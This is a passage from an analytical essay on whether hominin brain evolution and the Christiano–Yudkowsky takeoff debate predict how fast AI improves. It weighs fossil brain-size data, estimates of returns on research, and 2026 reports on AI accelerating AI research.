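But Hubbe and Harvati suggest that meat and cooking relaxed the limits on energy that had kept brains small. If so, brains could have grown without any improvement in their algorithms, just as a household may spend more on lighting because its income has risen. Part of Yudkowsky's conclusion would still hold, because the extra tissue had to be worth more than other uses of the energy.

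He also argues against the view that each equal gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, because hominin brains have grown only about fourfold since the split from chimpanzees, not a hundredfold. However, a fourfold increase is two doublings, and if each doubling adds the same amount of ability, hardware still has to grow exponentially for ability to rise in equal steps. The fossils exclude only versions of this rule in which the difference between *Australopithecus* and modern humans would take many doublings.

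Brain size is a partial guide to cognitive ability. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that absolute brain volume predicts the cognitive abilities of primate species better than measures that adjust for body mass. The link is weaker among living people. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, or about 9% of the variation in IQ, and notes that childhood nutrition and disease may explain some of it.

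Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, list average volumes that show how poorly size tracks time within the human family:

| Kind of hominin | Average volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 | 4 |
| *H. erectus* (Java and China) | 959 | 15 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 | 25 |
| *H. sapiens*, Pleistocene | 1,499 | 29 |
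| *H. sapiens*, living | 1,330 | over 500 |
| *H. naledi* | 512 | 2 |
| *H. floresiensis* | 426 | 1 |

*H. naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago and *H. floresiensis* lived on Flores until less than 100,000 years ago, yet their brains were about as large as those of hominins three million years earlier. Gingerich excluded both from his analysis because they lie outside the lineage leading to modern humans. That is a sensible way to trace human ancestry, but it means his curve follows a lineage already known to end in large brains. Püschel and colleagues included both species and found that they barely affected the results.

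Yudkowsky's discussion of brain size does not cover either species, and researchers did not announce *H. naledi* until 2015. By his reasoning, extra brain tissue must have been less useful to these two small-brained species, or energy harder for them to obtain. Tattersall and colleagues count at least three lineages of *Homo* in which brains grew independently. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, since it suggests that larger brains were not useful only to human ancestors. But these lineages were close relatives, and the two small-brained species show that even close relatives did not always evolve larger brains.

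Mental ability can also change without a change in brain size. Tattersall and colleagues note that australopiths, the group that includes *Australopithecus*, began to make stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago with no matching increase in brain volume. If toolmaking reflected better wiring, brains may also have improved in this way during the long periods when Gingerich's record shows no growth.

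Neanderthals had larger brains than living people, although by these averages not larger than those of *H. sapiens* in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. Yudkowsky accepts Neanderthals as relevant evidence, though they were not direct ancestors, and uses them to argue that the width of the birth canal was not yet a hard limit on human head size. If bigger heads were possible and did not spread, there was probably no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution.

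The averages for *H. sapiens* suggest that brains have since shrunk by about 11%. At Gingerich's long-run rate, brains took nearly 300,000 years to grow by the same amount. Yudkowsky replies that a smaller brain is not necessarily less intelligent, because better algorithms may do the same work with less tissue. But he concedes that if efficiency gains now shrink the brain instead of enlarging it, returns have levelled off. Either more thinking brings less reproductive benefit than it once did, or more tissue adds less thinking. Only the second would mean that intelligence had become harder to increase by adding tissue, and brain size does not show which explanation is right.

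## Does human evolution predict how fast AI will improve?

Even a perfect record of hominin intelligence would describe natural selection working on apes, and AI companies work differently. People draw two arguments from human evolution. One, which Yudkowsky made in 2013, is that hominin brains kept improving without a steep slowdown. The other, more common in later debates, is that a few million years of modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that builds nuclear reactors. If small changes can have such large effects, AI could go from minor importance to overwhelming power very quickly.

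### A change in what selection favoured

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published an influential reply to the second argument. Richard Ngo quotes it at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Christiano argued that chimpanzee evolution hardly selected for making technology, doing science or sharing knowledge, so simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at all three. Natural selection can't favor skills because they will matter to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain almost nothing from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if the group gains a great deal.

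If a breeder has always selected sheep for wool and then starts selecting for milk, milk yields may rise quickly. Christiano thinks human ancestors went through a similar change in what was being selected for. AI developers, by contrast, aim at usefulness throughout, so they should find the easy improvements early, and usefulness should grow more smoothly. It could still grow fast. Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and Ngo points out that even this would be much faster growth than any mainstream forecast.

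Yudkowsky also thinks selection shifted towards brains, but Christiano's version suggests that early returns would have been unusually high. When selection starts to favor a previously neglected trait, the easiest improvements are still available, just as Lenski's bacteria gained most in their first few thousand generations. The hominin record may cover only the steep beginning of a curve that later flattens. AI researchers have pursued ability from the start, so AI could already be further along its own curve.

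### Would developers miss something simple?

Ngo divides Christiano's argument into two questions. The first is whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Ngo's very rough estimates are a 50% chance that the first answer is yes and a 30% chance that the second is. Christiano's argument requires both answers to be yes, which would have a probability of 15% if the two were independent.

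On the first question, Ngo gives a 45% probability to the explanation that best fits Christiano's view: selection never favoured culture directly. A speaker gains nothing without a listener who has some reason to trust them. But chimpanzees show other kinds of altruism, which may have begun among relatives, so Ngo finds it odd that they didn't develop this kind too.

He gives 40% to the possibility that culture is of little use until other abilities are good enough. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. The skill then survives for about 1/(1 − p) rounds of copying, so raising p from 90% to 95% doubles its survival from ten rounds to twenty. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more valuable, even if selection never changed direction. In that case, AI might also improve suddenly, even if developers had wanted useful systems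 all along. He gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that culture was too complex for apes to acquire without better general abilities.

A commenter under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* replied that simple changes must have existed, since humans evolved, and that the important question is whether developers would miss similar ones. Ngo thinks they might miss them. He doubts that anyone would have predicted the benefits of culture for chimpanzees without seeing an example, and recalls that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind.

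Developers also leave most of a neural network's detailed design to automatic training. If they can train it only on easily measured tasks and must hope the skills carry over to others, they may be little better than natural selection at targeting the trait that matters. An idea that multiplies the value of computing power also produces a bigger jump if developers find it late, when computing power is plentiful. Ngo therefore finds Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing.

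### Thresholds and speed

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the 2018 essay online in September 2021. Yudkowsky granted that evolution didn't select apes or humans for general usefulness, and that a process which did would follow an "at least somewhat different" curve. But he argued that natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, and that brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans could also do chemistry, metallurgy and reactor physics. He concluded that at least one small change to an ape's brain opens up many fields at once, whatever selection was favouring at the time.

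This is good evidence that such a design exists, but weaker evidence that AI developers will reach it in a single step from something much less useful. Yudkowsky called it "very plausibly true" that AI would become general at an earlier stage than apes did, while still weaker than humans. But he didn't expect it to stay weak for long once its makers ran it on a hundred times as much hardware.

Christiano's case for a gradual transition depends on when AI overtakes human researchers. He argued that AI will at some point double the overall speed of AI research, after allowing for every bottleneck. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each takes half as long as the last, an unlimited number fit into a year. But AI should overtake people when it is about as productive as they are, and at that point doubling its impact should still take about a year. A system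 that could double its ability in ten seconds would have had predecessors that improved more slowly and overtook people first.

Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear pile, where a small change in k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, has a large effect. After 10,000 generations, a pile with a k of 0.999 has less than 0.005% of its original number of neutrons, while one with a k of 1.001 has about 22,000 times its original number. But how long this takes depends on the length of a generation, which is a fraction of a second for neutrons and has been months for AI models. AI research could therefore cross a similar threshold and still speed up gradually at first.

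### Culture and gains that happen once

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains human success mainly by accumulated knowledge. In his account, people without know-how passed down to them are not much more intelligent than other apes. As know-how accumulates, good learners have more surviving children, so selection produces larger brains and better social learning, which lead to more know-how. Most species never enter this loop because a large brain is a net advantage only if there is a lot to learn from others, which requires earlier generations to have already been good learners. Henrich speculates that life on the ground helped human ancestors past this barrier by freeing their hands for tools and pushing them into larger groups, where they could watch and copy each other.

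On this view, the gap between humans and chimpanzees greatly overstates the returns on better brains. AI may also have no comparable leap ahead, because language models learn from human writing from the start. Culture could even hide diminishing returns in the hominin record, since a growing stock of knowledge would make each small improvement in learning add more to reproductive success.

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects a related analogy, in which evolution slowly built human minds that then learned far faster than evolution could, so AI training will likewise build something that improves much faster than training can improve it. Culture is again a reason for doubt. Before culture, most of what an animal learned was lost when it died. AI companies can already keep and copy what a model has learned, so they don't have the same waste to eliminate.

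In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky discussed the possibility of one-time gains and accepted that the more of humanity's power comes from large populations and writing, the less comes from better brains. But he suggested that humans may be only "1% over the threshold" of sharing knowledge. People pass on skills slowly through speech and text, whereas AIs might transfer complete skills or run thousands of copies of the best researcher.

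Yudkowsky also considered the objection that sharing the first 1% of thinking might bring most of the benefit. Suppose a society's power is the amount of thinking it can pool. A thousand people who share 1% of their thinking pool the work of ten, which beats a hundred million people who share nothing and can each use only their own. But if the hundred million also share 1%, they pool the work of a million and beat a thousand people who share everything. He replied that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had, which is hard to explain if only the first step mattered.

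A similar argument is that humans have crossed a threshold of generality, above which a mind can understand anything that can be understood. Yudkowsky found this less convincing, because many people try and fail to understand linear algebra. With unlimited time and paper, they could carry out every step of a computer program that understood it, but they still wouldn't understand it themselves. So there is room for minds that understand more than people do.

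In a sense, all gains happen only once, since something like the steam engine can't be invented twice. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect new gains to stop with a species as young as ours, but he concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a supposed threshold. The human case shows that at least one large gain was possible, but not how many are still ahead.

### From evolution to engineering

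Yudkowsky turns a claim about natural selection into a forecast about AI by arguing that engineers should find each stage no harder than evolution did. For example, evolution rarely produces freely rotating wheels because a half-built wheel is of little use to an animal, but engineers can imagine the finished wheel and work towards it. The rule is plausible but has exceptions. Yudkowsky himself noted in 2013 that engineers had not yet built a fully self-replicating machine, although evolution had started from self-replication.

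Yudkowsky then imagines that engineers take eighty years to build AI at the level of *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they needed another ninety years to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on the first stage and about 1.8 million on the second. If the first stage took evolution 500 million years and engineering times followed the same proportions, engineers would finish the second in about three and a half months. Yudkowsky doesn't expect the proportions to match so exactly. He also argues that humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure, so anyone who could build a *Homo erectus* would already have built most of a human brain.

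But even if engineers find every stage easier than evolution did, they might find the early stages much easier and the late ones only slightly easier. Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible but considers it improbable because nobody has evidence for it. However, he also considers a thousandfold rise in selection pressure on brains, with which the last 1.8 million years could contain about as much selection on them as all the time since multicellular life began. This weakens his answer, because it would then be unsurprising if engineers took about as long on the late stage as on the early one.

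The forecast is also hard to check, because AI has not developed in the same order as animals. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky remarked that primates weren't writing code as well as Codex, an early AI coding tool, when they began to think deeply. Nobody can name the year AI reached the level of *Homo erectus*. In his 2013 report, he said that if the two stages did take equally long, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its mind.

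Observer selection, the bias of studying a planet where intelligence did evolve, is another possible source of error. Yudkowsky backs his lockpicker comparison with simple arithmetic. Suppose one lock takes anywhere from 0 to 200 hours to open and another from 0 to 20, with every time in each range equally likely. The few people who open both in a total of two hours are equally likely to have divided that time in any way, so the two locks look equally hard.

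Yudkowsky thinks evolution probably didn't need enormous luck at any step in the roughly fifty million years since our mouse-like ancestors, including the few million since *Australopithecus*. He finds a hidden barrier more plausible between spiders and lizards. AI that met the same barrier would stall below the level of a mouse. Engineers might still get past it, because a step that needs enormous luck under blind selection can be easy to design.

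### How much hardware does intelligence need?

Yudkowsky claims that large gains in intelligence do not require exponential growth in hardware. His main evidence is that hominin brains grew only fourfold. He adds that the mathematician John von Neumann did extraordinary work with a brain less than twice the normal size. An AI running on existing computers might therefore improve greatly, mostly through better software.

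AI developers have relied on hardware much more than this suggests. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. One year of that growth matches the whole increase in hominin brain size. Epoch also estimated that better software halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain each year. By these figures, hardware contributed more than software.

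These trends don't prove that the gains required so much hardware, since companies with money to spend may not look for the most economical method. Brain size is also a poor match for training compute, which depends on both how large a system is and how long it learns. It corresponds more closely to the computing power needed to run a finished model. But existing AI systems came from exponential growth in hardware, so the fourfold growth of the brain is little help in predicting what engineers need.

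Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden takeoff also relies partly on hardware. In the exchange with Christiano, he imagined giving a newly successful AI a hundred times as many chips, which evolution could never do with a brain. Training runs that grow fourfold a year take more than three years to grow a hundredfold. A sudden jump of that size is possible only if the project was using a small part of the hardware it could have bought. Christiano expected that competition would by then have pushed spending too high to leave much room for such a jump.

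### Measuring returns on AI research

Researchers can now estimate returns on AI research directly. Most of this evidence replaces the evolutionary argument, since it says nothing about whether Yudkowsky interpreted the hominin record correctly. Forethought, for instance, summarises returns in a number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, so that better software means proportionally more effort. In suitable units,

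dR/dt = R^r

where R is cumulative effort and R^r is the quality of the software. If r is 1, software improves exponentially. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1 it takes more. The square-root curve, on which a self-improving mind advances at a constant rate, has an r of 0.5.

In 2025 Forethought estimated that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of about 1.2. If r is 0.4, each doubling of software quality takes 2.8 times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and if r is 3.6, it takes 39% less. The range includes both Yudkowsky's "fizzle" and his explosion.

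By 2026 AI was doing enough research for its effect to be measurable. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks on internal performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

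The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists as one of the central conclusions that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

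This finding does bear on one part of the evolutionary argument, Yudkowsky's "folding in", which predicts that a self-improving system will probably stall or break through, with only a narrow range in between. METR instead found that AI moderately sped up research while people still worked alongside it, much as Christiano had predicted. But this middle stage could be short. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

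A doubling in pace is also a gain per unit of time, and says little about returns until one knows how much research effort went in. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. By this formula, doubling labour alone raises the pace by only 46%, and doubling the pace on the same computers takes about three and a half times as much labour. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for that reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than 50%.

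By contrast, the news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing abilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

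The two statements are easier to reconcile if AI was helping but progress was becoming harder. Total research effort could then have risen while the pace stayed the same, because each gain took more effort than the last. DeepMind's progress would have been steady despite diminishing returns, just as brain growth could be under rising selection pressure. If AI added little to total effort, steady progress would be compatible with constant returns.
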